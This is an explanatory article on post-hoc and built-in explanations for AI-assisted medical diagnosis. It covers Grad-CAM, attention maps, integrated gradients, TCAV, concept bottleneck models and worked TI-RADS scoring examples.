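# Post-hoc and Built-in Structured Explanations in AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis

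## What makes an explanation of an AI diagnosis post-hoc or built in?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help with diagnosis analyse mammograms, CT scans, ultrasound images, photographs of skin and digitised slides of tissue. Most are neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, and they return a diagnosis without reasons. Explainable AI tries to supply the reasons, and its methods fall into two families. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the model has reached its diagnosis and does not affect the result. A built-in explanation consists of the intermediate steps through which the model is designed to compute its diagnosis.

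Suppose a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, shows a mass with a spiculated margin, meaning that lines radiate from its edge. In an older study summarised by 2 Minute Medicine's *BI-RADS study identifies mammography features with high positive predictive values for carcinoma* (2025), 81% of lesions with such margins were cancer. Two AI systems analyse the image and both return "malignant".

The heatmap system goes straight from the pixels to a diagnosis. A separate procedure then estimates how much each region of the image mattered to that output and colours the image accordingly, so the radiologist sees a mammogram with a red patch on the mass. The findings-first system predicts the shape of the mass (irregular) and its margin (spiculated), then computes the chance of malignancy from those two predictions. Engineers call this design a concept bottleneck because any information from the image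 has to pass through the named findings to affect the diagnosis.

The heatmap system computes a diagnosis *y* = *f*(*x*) from the image *x*, and afterwards a heatmap *e* = *m*(*f*, *x*). Removing *m* leaves *y* unchanged. The findings-first system computes a list of findings *c* = *g*(*x*), and then the diagnosis *y* = *h*(*c*), so it can't produce a diagnosis without *g*. Changing one entry of *c*, say from "spiculated" to "circumscribed" (sharply outlined), can also change *y*. The two explanations may look much alike on the radiologist's screen, since both point to the edge of the same mass.

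### Image classifiers and vision-language models

The heatmap system is an ordinary image classifier, a program that assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels, with an extra procedure attached. A mammogram enters the program as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A deep neural network passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer gives a score for each label, such as an 82% likelihood of malignancy. The arithmetic uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training, over thousands of images with known diagnoses, until the scores fit the labels. Nobody programs in a definition of a spiculated margin. The score may come to depend on spiculation or on anything else that happens to accompany cancer in the training images, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

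A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time, computing each piece from the image, the question and everything it has written so far. A radiologist can ask it whether a mass is malignant and why, and get an answer that reads like a colleague's report. Whether the reasons come before or after the diagnosis depends largely on how the radiologist words the question.

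### BI-RADS, TI-RADS and Gleason grading

The terms "irregular" and "spiculated" come from a set of structured criteria, a published list of findings with rules for turning them into a category or grade. Radiologists and pathologists wrote these lists for each other, well before anyone used them to build or explain AI.

BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, belongs to the American College of Radiology (ACR). According to Minichetti and colleagues (2026) in *BI-RADS v2025 key updates and implications for breast imaging practice*, it is meant to standardise the vocabulary of breast imaging, make reports more consistent and link findings to recommendations for next steps. The ACR (2025) announced the current edition, v2025, on 1 December 2025. A table in the ACR's *BIRADS v2025 Whats New* compares it with the previous edition, the fifth, published in 2013.

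TI-RADS is a similar system for thyroid nodules, which radiologists examine by ultrasound. Several groups had used the name, borrowed from BI-RADS, before the ACR published its own version in the 2017 white paper *ACR Thyroid Imaging, Reporting and Data System (TI-RADS)*. According to *RADS ALPHABET*, the radiologist using that version gives points for five features (composition, brightness, shape, margin and bright specks), and the total determines the risk category. AuntMinnie's *Ultrasound MinnieCast episode 6 challenges in thyroid imaging* mentions a new edition planned for later in 2026, but the ACR does not appear to have released it by early December, so the 2017 edition is still current.

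Pathologists use Gleason grading to assess prostate cancer tissue under a microscope. Each growth pattern of the cancerous glands has a number, higher for more aggressive growth, and the pathologist adds two of these numbers, so a tumour of mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders (2025), in *Current grading of prostate cancer*, call the system the cornerstone of treatment decisions. Since 2014 the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) has sorted the scores into five Grade Groups. According to *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy*, these range from group 1 (a score of 6 or less) to group 5 (9 or 10). ISUP last revised its grading recommendations in 2019, and the European Association of Urology's prostate cancer guideline (2026) uses that version.

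These systems differ in how many of the steps from findings to verdict are explicit. In TI-RADS, all of them are. A solid nodule (2 points) that is hypoechoic, or darker than the gland around it (2 points), and has no other suspicious feature totals 4 points. On the ACR chart that puts it in level TR4, where a nodule 1.2 cm across needs only follow-up scans. If the nodule also has punctate echogenic foci, tiny bright specks worth 3 points, the total rises to 7 and the level to TR5, where the chart recommends a needle biopsy for anything of 1 cm or more. Gleason grading is nearly as explicit, because once the pathologist has named the patterns, the score is the sum of their grades.

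BI-RADS leaves more to judgement than TI-RADS. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines four terms for the shape of a mass and four for its margin. It also lists categories that correspond to likelihoods of cancer. Category 3 goes up to 2%, category 4C covers 50% to just under 95%, and category 5 starts at 95%. The form has no formula for getting from the terms to a category. The 81% figure for spiculated margins would put our mass in 4C, but a radiologist would weigh everything else in the image too. Designers who build a model on TI-RADS can copy the published sum into the model's last step, but with BI-RADS they have to let the model learn that step from data or make up their own rule.

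### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the model's output, and plausible if a clinician finds it convincing. People often confuse the two. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, distinguishes them and gives examples of explanations that are faithful but implausible and others that are plausible but unfaithful.

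Some models that detected pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) on chest X-rays relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. A heatmap that highlighted the drain would be faithful because the model did rely on it, but no radiologist would accept a drain as grounds for the diagnosis. The heatmap would be useful because it would expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease.

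The opposite case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The same review describes mammography models, trained on images from one manufacturer's machines, that picked up characteristics of the equipment which happened to correlate with the labels. If the heatmap system had this fault but its heatmap still coloured the mass, the radiologist would see red on the spot a human reader would have chosen, and would conclude that the model had responded to the spiculation. The review considers this the more worrying failure, because nobody can tell such an explanation from a faithful one by looking at it. An explanation of this kind is a rationalisation when it cites grounds that the decision did not depend on.

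Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is right. If the findings-first system labels the spiculated mass "round, circumscribed" and computes a low chance of cancer, its explanation is perfectly faithful but wrong. A radiologist who looks at the mass can see the error, which is a large part of the appeal of built-in explanations. Such errors are common enough in practice. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console* compared an AI's scoring of TI-RADS features with that of an expert panel on 276 nodules. Kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.02 for punctate echogenic foci and −0.08 for lobulated or irregular margins. Both features count heavily toward the total score, and the study suggests that these disagreements may explain why the AI and the panel distributed the nodules so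 differently among the risk categories.

### Timing and dependence

The distinction between post-hoc and built-in explanations involves both when the explanation appears and whether the diagnosis depends on it, meaning that a different explanation would have gone with a different diagnosis. "Post-hoc" is Latin for "after this", which can suggest that the distinction is only about timing. This confusion rarely shows because the heatmap comes after the diagnosis and doesn't affect it, while in the findings-first design the findings come first and the diagnosis depends on them.

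An explanation can be built into a model during training without the diagnosis depending on it. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 200 papers, counts a model as self-explainable if its designers made explanation part of training instead of adding it to a finished model. It therefore includes networks that generate a written explanation alongside the prediction. Such a network might have two output branches that draw on the same internal features, one returning "malignant" and the other writing "irregular mass with spiculated margin". The network itself produces the sentence alongside the diagnosis, but deleting the writing branch from the finished network would leave every diagnosis unchanged. Training the branches together may well have shaped the features they share, but each diagnosis is still made without using the generated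 text, just as it is made without using a post-hoc heatmap.

Chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer, is the intermediate case. The model computes each new word partly from the preceding words, so the reasoning can influence the diagnosis, whereas a heatmap cannot. But the model still has access to the image when it writes "malignant", so the diagnosis may depend on something in the image that the reasoning never mentions. The reasoning also has no fixed criteria. It may rely on the margin for one patient and on age or breast density for the next, and it may use descriptive terms that BI-RADS does not define. If a user instructs the model to go through the BI-RADS descriptors in order before it answers, the text will resemble the output of the findings-first system, but the computation still does not require the answer to follow from the descriptors.

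| Explanation | When it appears | Does the diagnosis depend on it? | Held to fixed criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the mass | After the diagnosis | No | No |
| Text from a parallel output branch | Alongside the diagnosis | No | Sometimes |
| Chain of thought | Before the diagnosis | Possibly | No |
| Shape and margin in the findings-first system | Before the diagnosis | Yes, by design | Yes |

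The last row includes the words "by design" because designers can intend a diagnosis to rest only on the named findings and still fail to achieve this. For instance, the numerical values that represent the findings may also carry other information.

The field's inconsistent vocabulary makes the distinction harder to follow. Writers call built-in methods intrinsic, ante-hoc, inherently interpretable or self-explainable. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reserves "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design and "explainability" for post-hoc techniques, but many other authors use the two words interchangeably.

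### How common each kind is

Most published research uses post-hoc explanations. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024. They classed 305 (82.2%) as post-hoc, 21 (5.7%) as intrinsically interpretable, and 45 (12.1%) as hybrids, which combine an interpretable model with a post-hoc method. Among the post-hoc studies, 163 used heatmaps or other visualisations and 111 scored the importance of input features. Only seven offered explanations in text, and six explained by example. The reviewers say post-hoc methods dominate largely because they are easy to implement and work with many kinds of network.

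Models like the findings-first system probably appear in fewer than 5.7% of the 371 studies, because the 21 intrinsically interpretable studies include simple linear models and rule sets that work on measurements taken from the scan. Only nine of the 21, or 2.4% of all the studies, built structure into a deep network, though a few of the hybrid studies may have done so too. One of the nine used a thyroid network organised around TI-RADS, and another used a lung-nodule network that predicts descriptive traits as well as malignancy.

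The review's categories are rough. It lists models that compare parts of an image with prototypes (stored patches from training images) under both the intrinsic and post-hoc headings. A study in which GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, set out its reasoning about thyroid ultrasound counts as post-hoc text. The review also leaves out tissue slides and dermoscopy (magnified images of skin) and stops at the end of 2024, so it has no bearing on Gleason grading and very little on vision-language models. Its figures are counts of papers, and only 45 of those papers reported any integration into a system that supports clinical decisions.

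In 178 of the 371 studies (48%), the researchers reported no validation of their explanations. The most common validation method, used in 104 studies, was to ask experts, usually whether the explanation seemed reasonable, which tests plausibility. Ten studies relied on quantitative metrics, but most of those metrics measured how good the predictions were and gave little evidence of whether the explanations were faithful.

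## How is an explanation produced after the diagnosis?

Developers often make heatmaps with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for photographs of everyday objects. The method works on any classifier built from convolutional layers, which scan an image for visual patterns.

### Grad-CAM

Before such a classifier computes a score, it turns the image into a stack of small grids. Each grid, or channel, has high numbers wherever a particular pattern occurs, but no one chose or named these patterns.

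Grad-CAM starts from the last of these stacks. For every square of every channel it computes the gradient, which is how much the score for "malignant" would change if the number in that square rose slightly. It averages the gradients in each channel to get one weight per channel, multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and sets any negative total to zero:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

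Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the number in row *i* and column *j* of channel *k*, *Z* is the number of squares in a channel, *y* is the score for the diagnosis and *L* is the heatmap.

Suppose the model that analyses our mammogram has only two channels, each a 2×2 grid. Channel 1 responds to radiating lines, and its gradients average 0.5, so more radiating lines raise the malignancy score. Channel 2 responds to smooth borders, and its gradients average −0.2.

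| Square | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 0.5 × channel 1 − 0.2 × channel 2 | Value on the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both bottom squares are blank on the heatmap, although the left one contains evidence against cancer and the right one contains nothing of interest. A radiologist can't tell from it that part of the mass lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because in a photograph they probably belong to another object, such as a dog next to the cat. In a mammogram, the features that favour "benign" may belong to the mass itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue slides, lists the loss of negative values among Grad-CAM's weaknesses. If the model has a separate score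 for "benign", Grad-CAM can make a second map for that score, but a reader who gets only the "malignant" map won't see the evidence against cancer.

Averaging the gradients also loses information. If the four gradients in channel 1 were 2, 0, 0 and 0, the average would still be 0.5. The top-right square would still light up, even though a small change there would not affect the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each square by its own gradient, which would leave that square blank.

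The map is also coarse. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, which software stretched over the whole image. A grid like that can mark a mass but not the fine lines at its edge, so it can't separate the margin's contribution from the shape's.

### Attention maps

A digitised tissue slide is too large for a network to process in one pass, so software cuts it into tiles. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz et al., 2026) used 141.1 million tiles from 10,484 slides, about 13,500 per slide. In a typical slide-level model, one network converts each tile into a list of numbers $h_i$, and another gives each tile an attention weight $a_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The model computes the diagnosis from the weighted average of these lists, $\sum_i a_i h_i$, and an attention map colours each tile according to its weight.

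The diagnosis depends on these weights, so an attention map shows a real part of the computation. But a tile's effect on the diagnosis depends on both $a_i$ and $h_i$, and the map shows only $a_i$. A tile of healthy glands may have a large weight because it is strong evidence against cancer, and it will be just as red on the map as a tile full of tumour. Qin and colleagues object that attention maps show where the evidence is concentrated but not which tissue features matter. They add that when a model classifies a slide as negative, an explanation that marks the supporting regions may highlight the entire slide.

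The colours can also mislead, because software usually rescales the weights within each slide so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Every slide then has a bright spot, even if it contains no cancer. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) made attention maps this way for a public set of slides and found strong false-positive regions in the tumour-free slides.

Training adjusts the weights to make the diagnosis accurate, not to pick out the tiles that support it. *ReaMIL* (2026) notes that high-attention tiles can be redundant, and *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) reports that removing the selected tiles barely changes the prediction.

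### Occlusion and integrated gradients

Occlusion requires no access to the model's internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of an image after another with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output each time. Suppose our mammogram has a malignancy score of 0.82, which falls to 0.30 when the square covers the mass. That patch gets a value of 0.52, the drop in the score. If covering another patch raises the score to 0.90, that patch gets −0.08. Unlike Grad-CAM, occlusion therefore keeps evidence against the diagnosis.

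The method is slow because the model has to run again for every position of the square. It also underrates redundant evidence. If the breast contains two spiculated masses and either alone would produce a high score, covering one changes little, so both get values near zero. LIME and SHAP, two methods that *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes, partly avoid this problem by testing many combinations of regions or features.

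Another difficulty is that a mammogram with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) warn in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that altering pixels may lower the score for this reason alone.

Their own method, integrated gradients, deals with a weakness of gradients. Suppose spiculation raises the malignancy score until the score reaches its maximum. Beyond that point slightly more or less spiculation makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, and a map of gradients would leave blank the feature that produced the score. Integrated gradients instead starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and changes it in small steps into the real one. The method computes each pixel's gradient at every step, takes the average, and multiplies it by the pixel's total change in brightness:

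$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula *x* is the image, *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a score that depends on a single number. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the number goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero. But between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's total change of 2 gives 1, the amount by which the score rose. Similarly, the values of all the pixels in an image add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. In practice, 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

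They also tried the method on a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The values clustered on what appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggests that the network responded to the lesions' boundaries.

The choice of baseline matters in radiology. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, a black pixel gets a value of zero against a black baseline, however much the diagnosis depends on it. A pneumothorax shows up as a dark area, so the most informative pixels could get very little credit. The method also gives each pixel a single number, so it can't show that two findings matter only in combination. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

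### Similar cases and counterfactual images

Some systems show the clinician similar images instead of colouring the one being diagnosed. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that did this for photographs of skin. The software represented each photograph as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. It then measured the cosine distance between the new image's embedding and that of each training image, which is small when the two lists have similar proportions. It displayed three of the closest images that had the same label as the classifier's prediction.

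This last condition matters when the classifier is wrong. If it mistakes a mole for a melanoma, the reader sees three melanomas that resemble the mole, even if the closest match in the whole collection was another mole. The display also doesn't show how the images are alike. Two photographs may have similar embeddings because the lesions have similar borders or because the lighting was the same.

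A counterfactual image shows how a picture could change so that the model would give a different diagnosis. For a mammogram that a model considers high-risk, it might show the same breast with a smaller or smoother lesion. Qin and colleagues built SCALE, which makes counterfactual images of tissue slides. They first trained a network to describe tiles of a slide using a set of 12,288 visual features, such as gland formation. Given a slide and a target diagnosis, SCALE selects a feature associated with the target and finds the tiles with the highest attention weights. It shifts those tiles' numerical representation toward the feature, and an image generator draws new tiles to match. The edited slide then goes back through the original model to check whether the diagnosis has changed.

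The share of tiles that had to be edited to change a prediction varied widely. In normal colon tissue, changing about 6% of the tiles brought the predicted probability of cancer close to 1. In prostate cancer, changing about 1% moved the prediction from Gleason pattern 4 to pattern 5 with a probability above 0.9. In head-and-neck tumours, some of which are linked to human papillomavirus (HPV), turning an HPV-negative prediction into a positive one required editing half the tiles, and even editing every tile raised the probability to only about 0.7. Six pathologists who didn't know which method had made each image found SCALE's images more plausible than those of the comparison methods 91.7% of the time.

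Unlike an attention map, this procedure shows that a specific change to the tissue in the image changes the output, but the original diagnosis may not have depended on the same feature. Many other edits might also flip the prediction, and the image generator may alter more than the intended feature.

### Sensitivity to a named concept

Researchers can also test whether a finished model responds to a finding that radiologists have a name for. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test for spiculation, a researcher collects images of spiculated masses and a comparison set. The model converts each image into activations, the numbers inside one of its layers, and a simple classifier finds the direction *v* that separates the activations of the two sets. For each malignant mammogram *x*, the researcher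 then computes how the malignancy score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Here *a*(*x*) stands for the activations and *h* for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score. The TCAV score is the fraction of malignant mammograms for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 90 out of 100, the score is 0.9. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, values near 0.5 as neutral and values near 0 as mostly negative.

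The score counts how often the effect is positive and ignores its size, so 90 tiny positive effects out of 100 give the same 0.9 as 90 decisive ones. Using the size of *S* wouldn't solve the problem. *Best of both worlds* (2021) notes that a large value does not quantify the concept's role in the decision. *S* can even be positive for a mass with a perfectly smooth edge, because it measures how more spiculation would affect the output, not whether the mass has any.

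The direction *v* may also represent something other than the intended concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that it can be entangled with other concepts or differ from layer to layer. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that one widely used way of fitting *v* may produce arbitrary TCAV scores. Researchers usually compare the TCAV score with scores for random directions to rule out chance.

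Labelled examples of each concept are expensive to collect in medicine. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) derives the direction from a written description instead, so a researcher can test a new finding by typing it in. In both versions, the concept is part of the test rather than the model. A model tested with TCAV may therefore never have used margins, unlike the findings-first system.

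### Written justifications

All the methods so far draw on the model's internal values or on its response to altered images, but a written justification doesn't require either. In the study by Xu and colleagues, a classifier assigned a label to a photograph of skin. The researchers then sent the photograph and the label to GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, with a prompt that presented the label as the diagnosis and asked for the reasons.

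The classifier computes *y* = *f*(*x*), and the language model then computes a text *t* = *q*(*x*, *y*). The second formula doesn't include *f*, so the text contains no information about how *f* computed *y*. If one classifier classifies a mole as melanoma because of its border, and another does so because there is a ruler in the photograph, the language model would produce the same justification for both, apart from random variation in the wording.

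As precautions, the prompt for the mole-or-melanoma task required GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, border and colour, to skip criteria without visual evidence, and to list only those it was certain of. But the prompt did not require GPT-4V to check whether the label was right, and it restricted the output to reasons.

One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that is benign but looks abnormal. The classifier labelled it melanoma, and GPT-4V then gave reasons for that label, including that the two halves of the mole did not match. Dysplastic nevi share some features with melanoma, so a search for signs of melanoma will find a few. If the label had been "nevus", the same procedure would probably have found signs of a harmless mole in the same photograph.

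Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often cited ambiguous criteria that the image only partly met. A reader who checks each sentence against the photograph may therefore find little to object to, even when the diagnosis is wrong. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness, and the study's supplement includes an explanation for a wrong diagnosis that they rated as high quality.

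The procedure generates a justification for every label it receives, so the share of justifications that support a wrong diagnosis equals the classifier's error rate. The classifier for moles and melanomas was right about 85% of the time on test images, averaged over the two classes. A second classifier, for a harder task, averaged 48% accuracy across four conditions that included Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis. If the researchers had not selected the images for their experiments with readers, about half the justifications for those four conditions would have supported the wrong disease.

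A vision-language model can also make the diagnosis and then explain it when a user asks why. The same network produces both, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever led to the diagnosis. But the model generates the explanation from text that already includes the diagnosis, just as GPT-4V's input included the label.

### Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.Rad 1.5, a vision-language model that the company Harrison.ai described in July 2026, combines several of these methods. It drafts reports and answers questions about plain X-rays and mammograms. Its training data came from about 6.5 million imaging studies, according to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026). The developers added a post-hoc explanation engine that uses the model's activations, gradients and attention weights, without retraining. They call the engine's methods "exploratory" rather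 than a finished or validated capability. No regulator has cleared the model for clinical use.

The engine makes a variant of the Grad-CAM heatmap for each answer, so questions about a pneumothorax and about rib fractures produce different maps of the same X-ray. It can also make a map for a single word of the answer, such as "effusion". Other maps use the model's attention weights, which are spread over many layers. One of these, attention rollout, combines the weights of successive layers to estimate how information flowed through the network. The developers offer several maps because gradient-based and attention-based maps fail in different ways, and they trust agreement between maps more than any single map.

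Mall and colleagues used two public sets of X-rays to test whether the highlighted region fell inside the box an expert had drawn around the finding. It did in 78.7% of the bone X-rays, and the model's answer was right in 90.2%. On chest X-rays, the region was right in 90.2% of cases but the answer in only 61.2%, so in at least 29% of cases the map marked the correct place while the answer was wrong. The developers take these results as evidence that the maps reflect what the model used and are not rationalisations. However, agreement with an expert's box makes a map plausible without showing that it is faithful. A radiologist therefore cannot tell much from a well-placed map about whether the answer is right.

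The developers also looked for concept directions, much as in TCAV, for 41 findings. They then pushed the model's activations along each direction while it was running and measured the change in the score for the finding's name. Pushing away from a finding lowered its score in all 41 cases. Pushing toward it raised the score consistently for only 19, and for 21 it lowered the score at both strengths they tried. For ankylosis (a fused joint), pushing either way lowered the score by almost the same amount, 9.9 and 9.7. The pushes were at least as large as the average activation, so they may simply have disrupted the model. The 19 findings whose scores rose when pushed toward and fell when pushed away are better evidence that the model uses the directions.

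In another test, the developers gave the model a synthetic chest X-ray with an apple in it. The model reported a breast prosthesis and kept to that answer when they challenged it. The heatmap was concentrated on the apple, so it correctly located the object behind the error, but it did not show that the model had misidentified the object.

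## How is a model made to diagnose through criteria fixed in advance?

The findings-first system from the mammogram example is a concept bottleneck. Its first part, *g*, predicts the findings, and its second part, *h*, computes the diagnosis from them:

$$y=h\big(g(x)\big)$$

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though the idea is older. They also showed how to convert an ordinary neural network to it. An engineer resizes one of the network's layers to hold exactly one number per finding, then trains each number to match its finding. The layers up to and including this one make up *g*, and the layers after it make up *h*.

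The training images need expert labels for the findings as well as the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, each labeled with an osteoarthritis severity grade from 0 to 3 and ratings of ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so the labels already followed structured criteria. After training, the model takes only the X-ray as input.

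### Training the two parts

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A concept bottleneck has one loss for the findings, $L_C$, and one for the diagnosis, $L_Y$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

In independent training, each part learns from the experts' labels without the other:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big),\qquad \hat h=\arg\min_h\sum_i L_Y\big(h(c_i),y_i\big)$$

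In use, however, *h* receives the predictions of *g*, with errors that it never met in training. Sequential training avoids this mismatch. Engineers train *g* first, in the same way, and then train *h* on its predictions:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_h\sum_i L_Y\big(h(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

Suppose *g* often labels indistinct (blurred) margins as spiculated. An independently trained *h* gives "spiculated" the weight a radiologist's report deserves, while a sequentially trained *h* gives it less because *g*'s label was often wrong in training. The lower weight helps as long as nobody intervenes, but *h* also applies it when a radiologist corrects the label to "spiculated" by hand.

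Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

$$\min_{g,h}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(h(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big)\Big]$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the findings in training. As λ approaches zero, the middle layer no longer has to match the findings, and the model becomes an ordinary network. A very large λ makes joint training equivalent to sequential training. At values in between, *g* can move a finding's value away from the experts' label if that improves the diagnosis.

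The table gives the typical size of the errors on the knee X-rays (the root mean square error), so lower is better.

| Training | Error in the grade | Average error in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint (λ = 1) | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The ordinary network has no layer for the findings, so Koh and colleagues got the last figure by training simple linear models to estimate the findings from the network's internal values, much as TCAV looks for a concept in a trained network. These estimates were less accurate than those read from a bottleneck.

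Basing the diagnosis on only ten numbers did not reduce accuracy here, and the sequential model needed only a quarter of the data to do about as well as the ordinary network. The knee is a favourable case because the grade largely summarises the findings. In a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 visible attributes, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint bottleneck 19.9% and the sequential one 24.3%.

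If the list of findings leaves out something useful, engineers can add a side channel, a direct connection from the image to the diagnosis. This may restore accuracy, but correcting a finding no longer corrects everything the diagnosis is based on. If a radiologist changes "spiculated" to "circumscribed", the side channel can still respond to the spicules, the lines radiating from the edge of the mass.

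### Yes-or-no findings and probabilities

For a criterion such as "spiculated", the network produces a score, which a standard formula (the logistic function) turns into a probability between 0 and 1. A hard bottleneck rounds the probability, so *h* receives 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent". A soft bottleneck gives *h* the probability itself or the raw score.

A hard bottleneck gives *h* the same value for two masses whose probabilities of being spiculated are 0.55 and 0.99. A soft bottleneck preserves the difference, which is useful because the first mass may well not be spiculated. But the extra precision also allows leakage, in which the exact value carries information about something other than the margin.

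Hard findings are also easier to correct, since the radiologist only has to replace a 0 with a 1. A raw score has no natural value for "yes", so in the bird task Koh and colleagues replaced the score with a high value from the training data (the 95th percentile) if the attribute was present and a low one (the 5th) if it was absent. They also tried a joint model that passed on probabilities instead of raw scores. Corrections worked better in that model, but its error rate without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

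### A worked example with TI-RADS

When *h* is the published TI-RADS chart, only *g* needs training. According to *ACR Thyroid Imaging, Reporting and Data System (TI-RADS)*, the reader chooses one option for each feature except echogenic foci (bright specks), where every option that applies counts. The model has to make the same choices.

Suppose the model predicts that a 1.2 cm nodule is solid, hypoechoic and taller than wide, with a smooth margin and no bright specks. The radiologist corrects the shape to wider than tall and agrees with the rest.

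| Feature | Model's finding | Points | After the correction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Solid | 2 | Solid | 2 |
| Echogenicity (brightness) | Hypoechoic | 2 | Hypoechoic | 2 |
| Shape | Taller than wide | 3 | Wider than tall | 0 |
| Margin | Smooth | 0 | Smooth | 0 |
| Echogenic foci | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** | | **4** |
| **Level** | TR5 | | TR4 | |
| **Advice at 1.2 cm** | Biopsy | | Follow-up scan | |

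TR5 nodules qualify for a biopsy at 1 cm, while TR4 nodules get follow-up scans from 1 cm and qualify for a biopsy at 1.5 cm. The radiologist can therefore overturn the advice by checking whether the nodule is taller than it is wide on the transverse image.

Many corrections would not change the advice. If the nodule also had punctate echogenic foci, worth 3 points, the totals would be 10 and 7, both in TR5. If it instead measured 1.6 cm, it would meet the chart's threshold for recommending a biopsy at either level.

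The choice between hard and soft findings can matter as much as a correction. Suppose the model gives "taller than wide" a probability of 0.6. A hard bottleneck rounds this up to "yes" and adds the full 3 points, for a total of 7. A soft one might add only 60% of the points, which makes the total 5.8 and the level TR4. The same prediction then leads to a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy. The chart has no rule for choosing between the two methods because it was written for readers who give whole points.

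The chart also has rules beyond adding up the points for each feature. A spongiform nodule, one made up mostly of tiny cysts, gets no points for any other feature. If calcification hides the inside of a nodule, the reader assumes that it is solid and gives 2 points for composition and 1 for echogenicity. No nodule can total exactly 1 point, because one that is part cystic and part solid (1 point) always gets at least one more for the brightness of its solid part. Engineers have to prevent a network that predicts each feature separately from producing invalid combinations, such as "mixed cystic and solid" with "anechoic" (echo-free), which would total 1. The chart uses "anechoic" only for nodules that are almost entirely cystic.

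The ACR committee set the points and thresholds using published studies, cancer registry data and expert opinion. A later revision, AI TI-RADS (2019), kept the five features but used an algorithm to refit the scoring to 1,325 nodules with known cell test results. In the revision, only solid nodules get points for composition, according to Radiopaedia, an online reference for radiologists. A model built on either version computes its answer from named findings, but models built on different versions can give different answers for the same nodule even if they predict the same findings.

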